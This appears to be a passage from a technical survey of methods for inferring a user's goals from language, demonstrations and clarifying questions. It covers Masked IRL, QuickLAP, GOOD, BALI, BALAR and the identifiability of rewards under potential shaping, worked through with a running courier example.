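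The accuracy is modest, given that the 91 games were those in which the players had communicated best. One reason is that the learner identified the intended flight only 74% of the time. When the researchers left out the rounds where it was wrong, its lead over the words-only version after six utterances grew to 6 points. Another is that α was the same for everyone. "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" might express a lasting preference for JetBlue or simply point to a flight on the list. A version that always relied on the right kind of evidence would have reached 62.9%.

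### Adding demonstrations to a command

Users can readily say what matters to them, but few could say that a metre of flower bed matters as much to them as two and a half minutes. Demonstrations contain information about such trade-offs, so researchers have combined them with language.

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) built an early neural-network system in *From Language to Goals*. They trained a single reward function for many household tasks. Its inputs are a command, such as "move the pan to the living room", and the robot's view of its surroundings. They used maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with ten demonstrations of each task. Each training step involves planning with a complete map of the house, but the trained reward function needs only the command and the view.

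The researchers used 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated houses and kept some houses out of training. In the held-out houses, a planner using the inferred reward succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 28.3% for a reward from GAIL's discriminator and 8.5% for a policy copied from perfect behaviour. This supports the old argument that an inferred goal carries over to new places better than copied behaviour does.

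However, the planner had a map of the new houses. When an ordinary reinforcement learning program had to explore them by trial and error, it succeeded only 8.0% of the time with the inferred reward. Much of the problem was that a distant goal is hard to find by chance, since the program did hardly better, at 9.2%, with a reward network trained directly on the true rewards. But when the researchers added hints that pointed towards the goal, success rose to 57.5% with that network and only 14.9% with the inferred reward. Small errors in the inferred reward were enough to mislead a program that was still exploring, though they made no difference to a planner that could locate the large reward at the goal.

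### Masked IRL

In the method of Fu and colleagues, a command only specifies the task for the reward function, which can still respond to irrelevant details that happen to match the demonstrations. For instance, if route A is also the shadiest, a network trained on the careful user's demonstrations might reward shade. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses the command to rule out such details. Its robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person, and the state consists of 19 numbers for positions and rotations. The method has three steps.

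1. **Clarify the instruction.** A user may say only "stay away". A language model receives these words, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points. It then suggests what would explain the difference. If the arm made a detour around the laptop, the instruction becomes "stay away from the laptop". If several explanations fit, the model returns all of them.
2. **Mark what matters.** A language model reads the clarified instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). This list is the mask, $m$.
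3. **Fit the reward with a penalty.** The program fits the demonstrations by maximum entropy, but adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E} \sum_{s \in \tau} \sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\, \big| r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell) \big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$-th number. If that number is irrelevant, changing it shouldn't change the reward, and λ sets how heavily the program is penalized for any change that occurs.

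For a linear reward, noise of size ε changes the reward by ε times the feature's weight. Hwang and colleagues draw ε uniformly between 0 and 1, so the average penalty is half the size of the weight. Fitting therefore shrinks the weights of irrelevant features towards zero, and the courier's supposed liking for shade would disappear.

A simpler approach is to delete the irrelevant numbers before fitting. This worked well when the mask was perfect but badly when a language model produced it, because any mistake permanently removed information. With a penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistake in the mask.

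In simulation, the researchers defined 242 possible preferences over five features, such as the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the mug. They measured how often an inferred reward scored the better of two new trajectories higher. Fu and colleagues' method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL.

To test vague instructions, the researchers left out either the object, as in "stay close", or the relation, as in "table". The language model recovered the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The table shows the effect on the masks. Precision is the share of marked numbers that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked.

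| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Clarifying removed many false alarms but slightly lowered recall. Misses are more worrying than false alarms, because the penalty then trains the reward to be insensitive to something the user cares about. The test was also fairly easy, because it covered six preferences, each about a single object, and the researchers trained the final reward on the most accurate of five attempts at clarification.

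Finally, two experts guided a real arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers used each inferred reward to pick the best of a set of trajectories and measured the **regret**, which is the true reward lost compared with the best possible choice. Regret was 44.8% lower than with the method of Fu and colleagues when the masks came from a language model and 59.4% lower when the masks were perfect, so better masks would still help. The experts were assigned their preferences, so it is unclear how well the method works for users who are vague about their own wishes.

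The deeper difficulty is again how to interpret what the user doesn't mention. Suppose the careful user says "keep off the flowers" and the language model marks minutes as irrelevant. A strong penalty would then push $a$ to zero. Given a choice between a 30-minute detour and a 5-minute path across one metre of flower bed, the courier would take the detour, which costs the user 6.0 instead of 1.5.

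### New objects, new features and amounts

A mask can only select features the reward already has. Two methods from 2026 extend the approach to things the original demonstrations didn't include.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the inferred reward unchanged and translates new situations into familiar ones. A language model compares the demonstrations with ordinary behaviour and summarises the intention, for example "pack art supplies". When the robot meets an unfamiliar object, the model checks whether it serves the same intention as something in the demonstrations. Modelling clay counts as a paintbrush, but a toothbrush doesn't, despite its similar name and shape. In four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects, the translated rewards picked the better of two trajectories more often than rewards that relied on similar looks or names. They improved on the next best method by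 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones.

The result depends on how broadly the model states the intention. If it infers that the careful user wants to protect plants, the courier will also avoid a vegetable patch, but if it infers that the user wants to protect flowers, the courier will drive over the cabbages. Amin and colleagues note that the level of generality can vary unpredictably, and that their system proceeds even when its inference is uncertain.

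*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that lets users correct the list of features as they go. FLEX can respond to "don't spill coffee on my laptop" by adding the distance to the laptop, widening it to all electronics, and removing a feature that no longer matters. Demonstrations then set the weights. In a simulated task that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best), compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features and 0.83 for one that could only remove them. Twelve people who corrected a simulated arm also felt that FLEX understood their intentions better than these two methods did. But FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, which fails for unusual personal preferences. It also uses words only to decide *which* features matter,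 so it ignores the "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop".

QuickLAP, from Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, does estimate amounts. It combines a remark with a physical correction, such as a nudge of the steering wheel. For each feature, it updates the weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\, \Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i \sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

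where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the correction changed the feature, $\mu_i$ is the change in weight that a language model reads from the words, and $\sigma_i^2$ is large when the model is unsure of that reading. $\Lambda_i$ is large for features the remark doesn't seem to concern, which keeps their weights almost fixed.

Suppose the courier estimates that $a$ = 0.3 and $b$ = 0.2, and the user steers it from route B to route A, which adds 3 minutes and saves 2 metres of flower bed. If the user says nothing and Λ = 10 for both features, the update gives $a$ = 0 and $b$ = 0.4, as if the user no longer cared about time. If the user also says "mind the flowers", and the language model converts this to an increase of 0.3 in $b$, with σ² = 0.1, the update raises $b$ to 0.45. Setting Λ to 1,000 for minutes, which the user didn't mention, keeps $a$ at about 0.3. Keeping the old estimate is much safer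 here than treating time as irrelevant.

In a driving simulator with a traffic cone and a puddle, QuickLAP's error in the weights was 0.08, compared with 0.59 for learning from corrections alone. A version that updated the weights only from the language model's reading did about as well in simulation, where the scripted remarks matched the features closely. Fifteen non-experts also used a real steering wheel to teach a simulated car. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature, and the full method made significantly smaller errors than the language-only version. The formula assumes that the language model's readings are right on average. If the model consistently overestimates how strongly the user means "mind the flowers", each repetition will push the weight further in the wrong direction.

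## Asking questions: inferring a goal through dialogue

When the user volunteers a remark, the courier learns only about what the user thought to mention. By asking a question, the courier can learn about what it is unsure of, but the question takes the user's time and may influence the answer. A program that infers a goal by asking questions works in a loop.

1. List the possible goals and give each a probability.
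2. Choose a question and ask it.
3. Update the probabilities with the answer.
4. Revise the list, dropping goals that have become improbable and adding new ones if none of the old ones fits.
5. Act if another question isn't worth the trouble. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The third step is the usual Bayesian update. The hard parts are making the list, choosing the question, and knowing when to stop.

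### Choosing the question

The standard measure of a question is its **expected information gain**, the average amount by which the answer will reduce uncertainty about the goal. Uncertainty here means entropy, $H(p) = -\sum p \log_2 p$, measured in bits. Two equally probable goals have an entropy of 1 bit, and a goal known for certain has an entropy of 0. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$ and goals $g$,

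$$\text{EIG}(q) = H\big[P(y \mid q)\big] - \sum_g P(g)\, H\big[P(y \mid q, g)\big]$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew the goal. A question is valuable when the answer is hard to predict mainly because the learner doesn't know the goal.

Suppose the courier's user is equally likely to be careful or hurried, and answers questions about routes in the noisily rational way at temperature 1. When asked "A or C?", the careful user picks A with probability 0.881 and the hurried one with probability 0.130. The overall probability of A is 0.505, so the first term, the entropy of the answer when the user's type is unknown, is 1.00 bits. The entropy is 0.53 bits for the careful user and 0.56 for the hurried one, an average of 0.54. Subtracting this average from the first term shows that the answer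 gives an average of 0.46 bits of information about the user's type.

| Question | Careful user picks the first route | Hurried user picks the first route | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C? | 0.881 | 0.130 | 0.46 bits |
| A, B or C? | 0.554 | 0.088 | 0.30 bits |
| B or C? | 0.832 | 0.354 | 0.18 bits |
| A or B? | 0.599 | 0.214 | 0.11 bits |

If people always picked their favourite, all four questions would give a full bit of information, because the two users rank the routes in opposite orders. The questions differ only because people's choices are noisy. The careful user barely prefers A to B, so that answer is unreliable. Adding B to "A or C?" makes the question less informative, because both users pick B about a third of the time.

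The formula treats errors as independent, so it also gives a positive value to asking the same question again, even though most people would give the same answer. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, built a film recommender that chose questions by expected information gain. On 6% of its turns, it asked again about an earlier pair of films, although its simulated user always answered a repeated question the same way.

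Choosing the best next question also ignores what might be asked later. Even so, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) proved in *BALAR* that a program choosing one question at a time gains, on average, at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as much information as the best fixed set of the same number of questions. The proof assumes that answers to different questions are independent once the goal is known.

### Deciding when to stop

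More information doesn't always lead to a better decision. Suppose the courier is in the new neighbourhood and has to choose between D and E. A careful user loses 0.3 if the courier takes E, and a hurried user loses 2.7 if it takes D, so D is the better choice only if the probability of "careful" is above 0.9. At even odds the courier should take E. Asking "A or C?", the most informative question in the table, can't change that choice. If the user says A, the probability rises only to 0.87, and if the user says C, the case for E gets stronger.

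If the user also picks B when asked a second question, "B or C?", the probability of "careful" reaches 0.94 and the courier switches to D. Averaged over all possible answers, the two questions together improve a delivery by about 0.05, which is worth 14 seconds to the careful user. That hardly justifies two interruptions for a single parcel, but it could for someone who orders every day.

This calculation needs a reward for each action under each goal, which a program working from free conversation seldom has. Most of the systems below use a simpler rule based on how uncertain they are.

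### Combining words and actions

An early system used language models for only one part of the process and kept a fixed list of goals. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) studied a maze in which a person and a robot cooperate to fetch one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. The person gives one instruction at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?", and then both move. Neither asks clarifying questions, but the method shows how to combine what someone says with what they do.

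For each gem, the program works out the best joint plan and picks out the robot's important actions, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key. It gives these actions to GPT-3 along with a few examples, and uses the probability GPT-3 assigns to the instruction as the likelihood for that gem. The program multiplies this by the likelihood of each later move, which comes from the noisily rational model. In one maze, when the person asked for the blue door, the green gem became improbable because the person could reach it alone, and the red gem became improbable because it was nearer the red door. The program then had to use the team's movements to decide between the yellow and blue gems.

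Ying and colleagues compared the program with 120 people who watched animations of the teams and guessed the goal. Half the participants also saw the instructions. With instructions, the program's probabilities correlated at 0.965 with the average human judgement. Before anyone had moved, the instruction alone raised the program's probability for the true gem from 0.25 to 0.64. By the end of the run, the probability was 0.99 with the instruction and 0.98 without, so in these tasks language mainly made inference faster. Speed matters because an assistant needs to infer the goal while it can still help.

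The program assumes that people describe the best plan and mention everything important in it. Ying and colleagues noticed that its inferences could go wrong when the person stood still for a few extra steps.

### When nobody can list the goals

It is easy to list the possible goals when they are four gems, but much harder when they are all the things someone might want from a grocery order. One alternative is to work without a list. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model asks a person questions, and a language model then reads the transcript and predicts that person's judgements about new cases. The inferred goal stays implicit in the conversation. Questions can also bring out interests that a person forgets to mention. Someone describing their reading tastes unprompted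 might mention science and forget tennis, but a question about hobbies would remind them of it.

GATE is unusual in this literature because its main tests used real people with their own preferences. Participants spent five minutes answering the model's questions, writing a description of what they wanted, or labelling examples. They then judged a set of new cases, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted those judgements. The three tasks were recommending articles, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and checking email addresses. For articles and email addresses, the model made better predictions after asking open-ended questions than after reading written descriptions. For the bread task, the two methods worked about equally well. Participants also found that answering questions took less effort than writing descriptions or labelling examples. The first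 version of GATE (2023) concluded more cautiously that the approach was "sometimes" more accurate.

They also tried letting people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself or followed the latest reply and lost track of the task. A program that keeps an explicit record of possible goals might avoid this, and would also quantify its uncertainty. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) built such a program, GOOD, in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. It records each possible goal as a sentence, such as "I want cocoa", and language models supply everything the loop needs.

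- To get a likelihood, the program prompts a model to play a person with a particular goal and reads off the probability that the model gives to the user's actual words. "I want a cake" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. Repeating this for every goal and dividing by the total gives the posterior.
- To notice that the list is incomplete, it adds an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model plays a person without being told what that person wants. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", neither cocoa nor noodles makes the words more probable than this does, so the program asks a language model to propose new goals.
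- To keep the list short, it removes goals that a language model judges unsuitable or that have stayed least probable for several rounds.

The program acts after every round, using the few most probable goals, without waiting until it is certain. It lets a language model write the questions freely, without calculating their expected information gain.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on ten shopping tasks and five household tasks in a simulator, with another language model as the user. They compared it with two simpler versions. In one, a language model picked the most likely goal from the list directly, without the role-play. GOOD did significantly better than this version in both settings. In the other, a language model chose actions from the whole conversation, without a list of goals. Human ratings of this version and GOOD did not differ significantly in either setting, though language model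 raters preferred GOOD on the shopping tasks. Explicit goals therefore had no clear benefit for the final result, but with one run per task and 13 to 19 human raters, the tests could easily have missed a small one.

### Watching while asking

People who are already working on a task reveal a lot about their goal without being asked. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes BALI, a system that helps someone cook and infers their goal from their actions as well as their words. For example, a person might make a vague request, such as "I want a quick Italian dinner", and start boiling water. After each step, a language model suggests dishes and scores how well each one fits the words and actions so far. BALI then looks a few steps ahead and chooses an action that would help with the likely dishes.

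BALI asks a question when its entropy over the dishes exceeds an interruption cost multiplied by the logarithm of the number of dishes. The cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. Suppose the courier follows the same rule with two possible goals, and its cost falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over ten minutes. At even odds its entropy is 1 bit, so it asks "A or C?" The answer reduces the entropy to about 0.55 bits, so the courier has to wait nearly six minutes before asking again. When BALI asks, it picks the question with the highest expected reduction in entropy, such as "warm or chilled?" to separate oatmeal from a parfait. BALI may interrupt even when none of its questions would help, because it decides whether to ask based on its total uncertainty rather than on how much of it a question could remove.

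Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulations with 30 recipes that BALI hadn't been given in advance. The table shows how often BALI ranked the true recipe first or in its top three, and how many unnecessary steps the robot took.

| Method | First guess right | In top three | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (small) | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| Actions alone | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
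| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions (small model) | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions (large model) | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

Adding actions to words hardly improved the first guess, but unnecessary steps fell by more than half, partly because BALI also plans ahead and the language-only methods don't. Asking roughly two questions per meal improved the first guess by around 20 percentage points. With questions, the last wrong guess reportedly came within the first 7% of a meal on average, which is hard to reconcile with a first guess that was wrong more than a fifth of the time.

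The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. In the test with real people, members of the same research group cooked three meals, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step.

### Letting a program do the arithmetic

Language models are good at suggesting what might matter but less reliable at keeping track of probabilities, so BALAR, from Echarghaoui and colleagues, leaves the probabilities to an ordinary program. Given a vague request, such as a patient asking about headaches, a language model proposes several dimensions on which the answer could depend. One might be the pattern of the attacks, with the values "acute", "chronic" and "episodic". The model also writes questions and labels each possible answer "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely" given each value. The program turns these labels into probabilities and chooses the question with the highest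 expected information gain. The user replies in their own words, the language model judges which of the expected answers the reply matches, and the program updates the posterior.

On tasks with a fixed set of final answers, BALAR stops when one answer reaches a chosen probability, such as 90%. It adds a new dimension to its list when the information expected from its best question, multiplied by the number of rounds left, is less than the gap between the current entropy and the target entropy. Suppose the courier starts at even odds between the two users and wants to be 90% sure which one it has. It must reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gap of 0.53 bits. "A or C?" is expected to remove 0.46 bits, so if the courier has only one question left, it should look for something else to ask about. If it has two left, it can keep its current list, because the estimate doubles to 0.92 bits.

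BALAR's best configuration reached 73.6% accuracy on 140 simulated medical cases, compared with 83.6% for the same language model when it had all the patient's information from the start. Echarghaoui and colleagues then changed one part of BALAR at a time, in a version limited to ten questions.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chooses questions by expected information gain | 67.9% |
| Language model chooses the question | 61.4% |
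| Never adds dimensions | 58.6% |
| Chooses questions at random | 52.1% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the advantage over random questions is clear, but the advantage over the language model's own choice is uncertain.

### Teaching a model to ask

Running a separate program around a language model takes many calls to the model, so researchers have tried to train the model itself to ask good questions. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had a model question role-played users and trained it on the questions that made a good final response more probable. After two rounds, judges preferred its responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, borrowed an idea from diffusion models. They removed facts from a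 user's profile one at a time, the most specific first, and trained a model to ask questions that would restore each one. The model therefore learned to start with general questions ("What genres do you like?") and move on to specific ones.

Li, Chang and Garcia instead trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to imitate a Bayesian program. They used three tasks: finding the contents of hidden logic circuits, recommending a film after ten questions about pairs of other films, and guessing a secret word. The program kept a probability distribution over the hidden facts and always asked the most informative question. The model learned to write a summary of this distribution before each question.

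| Task and measure | Before training | After training | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: all three exactly right | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Films: rank of the recommendation (0 is the user's favourite, 0.5 is chance) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Words: average number of guesses | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The written beliefs were essential on two of the tasks. A model trained only on the questions and final answers recommended the user's favourite film 8.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for one that also wrote down its beliefs. The first model's main problem was drawing conclusions from the user's replies, not asking questions. When the researchers gave its transcripts to a Bayesian program, the program often found the right film.

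However, a model trained on two of the tasks did no better than the untrained model on the third. It had learned procedures for particular puzzles instead of a general ability to find things out. The method also needs a teacher that knows all the possible hidden facts and how they determine the answers, and no such teacher exists for most of what people want.

Without training, small models can be very poor at asking questions. When Echarghaoui and colleagues gave the same Llama model 25 turns to question a simulated patient, it typically asked only two or three different questions. Training it to imitate BALAR raised the number to between five and seven, and the accuracy of a diagnosis based on the answers rose from 67.5% to as much as 75.6%.

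Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether somewhat larger open models would ask about goals that a user had left out. In their motivating example, a user tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead immediately empties the user's current account. In the experiments, a model received some of a user's goals and the plan the user had in mind, and had to name all the goals. No model asked a question on its own initiative, but the prompt requested an immediate answer, which gave little encouragement to ask.

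Telling the models to ask questions helped in some cases and hurt in others. On a block-stacking task, Gemma 4 26B identified exactly the right goals 42% of the time after asking questions, up from 13%. On a task about planetary rovers, Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 52% to 37%. One reason asking sometimes hurt is that the answers led the models to add goals the user didn't have. Across all five kinds of task, the share of Qwen's responses with at least one extra goal rose from 11% to 36%.

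### When the true goal is not on the list

Leaving the user's goal out of the options the learner considers is more dangerous than getting a vague answer, because the learner can still become confident in a wrong goal. Suppose the courier considers only careful and hurried users, but its user is the third one from the previous section, with $a$ = 0.3 and $b$ = 0.3. This user prefers A to C only slightly, and over 20 days might answer "A or C?" with A 11 times and C 9 times. The probability the courier assigns to "careful" then rises to 96%. In the new neighbourhood it takes D, although this user would prefer E.

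A careful user should have picked A about 18 times, so the record fits "careful" poorly. GOOD's Unspecified Goal is designed to catch this. If it stands for someone who picks at random, the 20 answers are about 800 times as probable under it as under "careful", so the program would look for new goals. BALAR would miss the problem because it adds dimensions only when its confidence stays too low. Here its confidence is already above 90%, so it would stop asking and act. A learner needs to check how well its most probable goal explains the answers, as well as how much more probable that goal is than the others.

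Even a good alarm only prompts a language model to suggest more goals. If the user dislikes route A because of a quarrel with a neighbour, the model may never suggest that reason. An open question, such as "Is there anything about these routes I should know?", is more likely to reveal it. But a program can't calculate the expected information gain of an answer it hasn't generated.

### Real people and simulated ones

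Apart from GATE and the three meals in BALI, all the tests of questioning above used simulated users, which differ from people in ways that mostly make the results look better. They know what they want, answer every question and never get bored. In Sikes and Sreedharan's experiments, the simulated user often just listed all its goals, which left nothing to infer. At other times it misled the models, for instance by saying that it had no goals beyond those already stated. Montazeralghaem and colleagues made their simulated user slightly more realistic by having it say "I don't know" when its profile had no answer.

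Fatigue is hard to simulate, so designers have to guess how much an interruption will bother the user. Li, Tamkin and colleagues weigh the user's effort against accuracy, but in their experiments they gave every method the same five minutes. They found that answering questions takes less effort than writing a description, which is encouraging for a short session but doesn't show whether the same is true when a household robot asks its fortieth question.

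Questions can also change what people want, or at least what they say they want. Even the hurried user would probably answer yes to "Should I protect the flowers?", because nobody in the courier example likes trampled flowers. A learner would be wrong to infer from that answer that the user is careful. Asking "A or C?" instead makes the user weigh flowers against time. GATE's participants said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. The questions may have uncovered preferences people already had, or created new ones. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because participants judged the test cases after the conversation, so the model's predictions would have matched any opinions the questions had changed. Ma and colleagues also leave the effect of questions on preferences to future work.

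### Instructions and inferred goals

After a conversation, an assistant's inferred goal can conflict with the user's latest instruction. Suppose the courier is 96% sure that its user is careful, and the user says "Take C". If the courier treats the instruction only as more evidence about the user's goal, the probability of "careful" falls to 75%. Route B then has the highest expected reward, so the courier would take B instead. This would be sensible if its list of goals and its model of the user were right, but the example of the third user shows that a courier can be wrong even when it is 96% sure.

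OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, addresses this tension. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it wants models to understand people's intentions and values, beyond interpreting specific instructions. But it treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under this approach, the courier would normally take route C. Its inferences about the user would matter more when the instructions don't settle the question, as when the user says only "deliver this" without naming a route.

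## Which rewards the evidence cannot tell apart, and whether they transfer

Even if the courier's user chooses exactly as the noisily rational model predicts, and the learner can watch indefinitely, many different rewards would still explain everything the user does. Some differences between these rewards never matter, but others can send the courier down the wrong route, though only once it moves to a new neighbourhood.

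### What unlimited data leaves open

A learner can't infer the scale of a reward from behaviour alone. Someone who always takes the best option would act the same way if all their rewards doubled. For a noisily rational user, doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so weights of 0.2 and 0.5 at temperature 1 are equivalent to 0.4 and 1.0 at temperature 2. The learner has to assume a temperature to fix the scale. Scale doesn't affect which route is best, but it matters when the courier weighs a better route against something else, such as annoying the user with a question.

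Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as all runs last equally long. Demonstrations give no evidence about the reward in places the demonstrator can't reach. If the only bridge in town is closed, any reward for crossing it fits the demonstrations, so the learner may have the wrong one when the bridge opens.

The least obvious ambiguity is **potential shaping**, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

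$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Entering a state now earns its discounted potential, and leaving it costs the same potential. Over a run of $n$ steps, the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because everything in between cancels. If the run ends in a state with zero potential, or continues for ever so that $\gamma^n$ shrinks to nothing, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. All runs from the same starting point lose the same amount, so the best one is still the best.

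For example, suppose the courier can turn left out of the shop and go through the square, or turn right and go through the park. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 for the square and zero everywhere else gives these rewards:

| Route | True reward, step 1 | True reward, step 2 | Shaped reward, step 1 | Shaped reward, step 2 | Return under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, through the square | −1 | −1 | 8 | −11 | −1.9 |
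| Right, through the park | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.4 |

Now the council changes the road layout, so that turning left leads to the park and turning right leads to the square. The true costs of the turns and of the second steps stay the same, so turning right is still better by 0.5. But if the learner stored a reward for each state and action, the bonus stays with the left turn and the charge stays with the square. Under the learned reward, turning left is now worth 8 − 0.9 = 7.1, and turning right is worth −0.5 − 9.9 = −10.4. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, gives this as the reason inferred rewards can fail when the dynamics change. A reward that also took the next state as an input would avoid the problem, because the bonus would move with the square.

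### The feasible reward set

The **feasible reward set** contains every reward under which the demonstrator would have behaved as observed. Its size depends on the assumed model of how the demonstrator chooses. If the demonstrator always takes the best option, the set is large, as Ng and Russell described in 2000.

For a noisily rational demonstrator, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set exactly. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Then exactly one reward produces both the observed policy π and these numbers as the long-run values of the states:

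$$r(s,a) = T \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

$T$ is the temperature and $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −$v$, so shaping is the only ambiguity left once the learner knows the policy, the temperature and the dynamics.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A town with 100 junctions and four actions at each has 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities at each junction must sum to 1. The other 100 needed are the values $v(s)$, one for each junction.

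The courier's original problem is simpler, because a delivery is a single decision and the reward has just two weights, but it can still be ambiguous. If the user's neighbourhood has only routes A and B, knowing exactly how often the user takes each route gives only one equation for the two weights, 2$b$ − 3$a$ = 0.4. Each pair of weights below satisfies it, and so predicts that the user takes A 59.9% of the time.

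| $a$ | $b$ | Reward of D | Reward of E | Better route in the new neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −2.4 | −2.7 | D |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | D |
| 1 | 1.7 | −12.0 | −11.1 | E |

Every solution with $a$ below 0.4 favours D, and every solution with $a$ above 0.4 favours E. More deliveries along A and B can't narrow down the solutions. If the learner also sees the user choose between B and C, it gets a second equation, 4$b$ − 2$a$ = 1.6, and only $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.5 satisfy both equations.

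### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to exclude shaping is to let the reward depend only on the current state, not the action. Fu and colleagues proved that this works under certain conditions if the true reward also has this form. A shaping term usually differs between actions because they lead to different states. It can be the same for every action only if all possible next states have the same potential. If these equalities link all the states, the potential is the same everywhere, so the inferred reward differs from the true one only by a constant and leads to the right policy under any dynamics.

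Two states are connected in this sense if the courier could reach either in one step from the same place, or if a chain of such pairs joins them. The condition fails in a town where junctions lead only to streets and streets only to junctions. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every junction and subtracting 1 from the reward of every street has no effect on behaviour, because the discounted loss at the next street cancels the gain at each junction (0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0). Letting the courier wait where it is would connect the two groups.

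Cao and colleagues pointed out that this condition isn't enough. If only one action is ever available, the learner finds out nothing by watching, however well connected the states are. In their corrected version, either the dynamics must be deterministic or each state must offer at least as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

AIRL applies this idea by splitting the learned function in its discriminator into two parts, $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$. The second network, $h$, learns the shaping, and the designer keeps only $g$ as the reward. Fu and colleagues tested this in a maze whose wall moved after training. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. A reward that could also depend on the action encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked.

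In a harder test, they inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl forwards and got a return of 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied with GAIL got −59. The inferred reward therefore transferred, but training on it produced less than half the return of training on the true reward.

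Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance when the dynamics stay the same. On the simulated cheetah, AIRL got a return of 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. A state-only reward can't penalize sharp turns or wasted effort, for example. The proofs also assume a perfect fit, and in Diwan and colleagues' tests, new policies trained on AIRL's rewards performed poorly even under the original dynamics.

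### Watching in two environments

Evidence from a second environment can rule out shaping without restricting the reward. In the example of the square and the park, the user turns right 62% of the time at temperature 1, both before and after the change in road layout. The shaped reward predicts the same 62% before the change, but afterwards it gives a right turn a probability of about 1 in 40 million, so observing a single right turn is enough to reject it.

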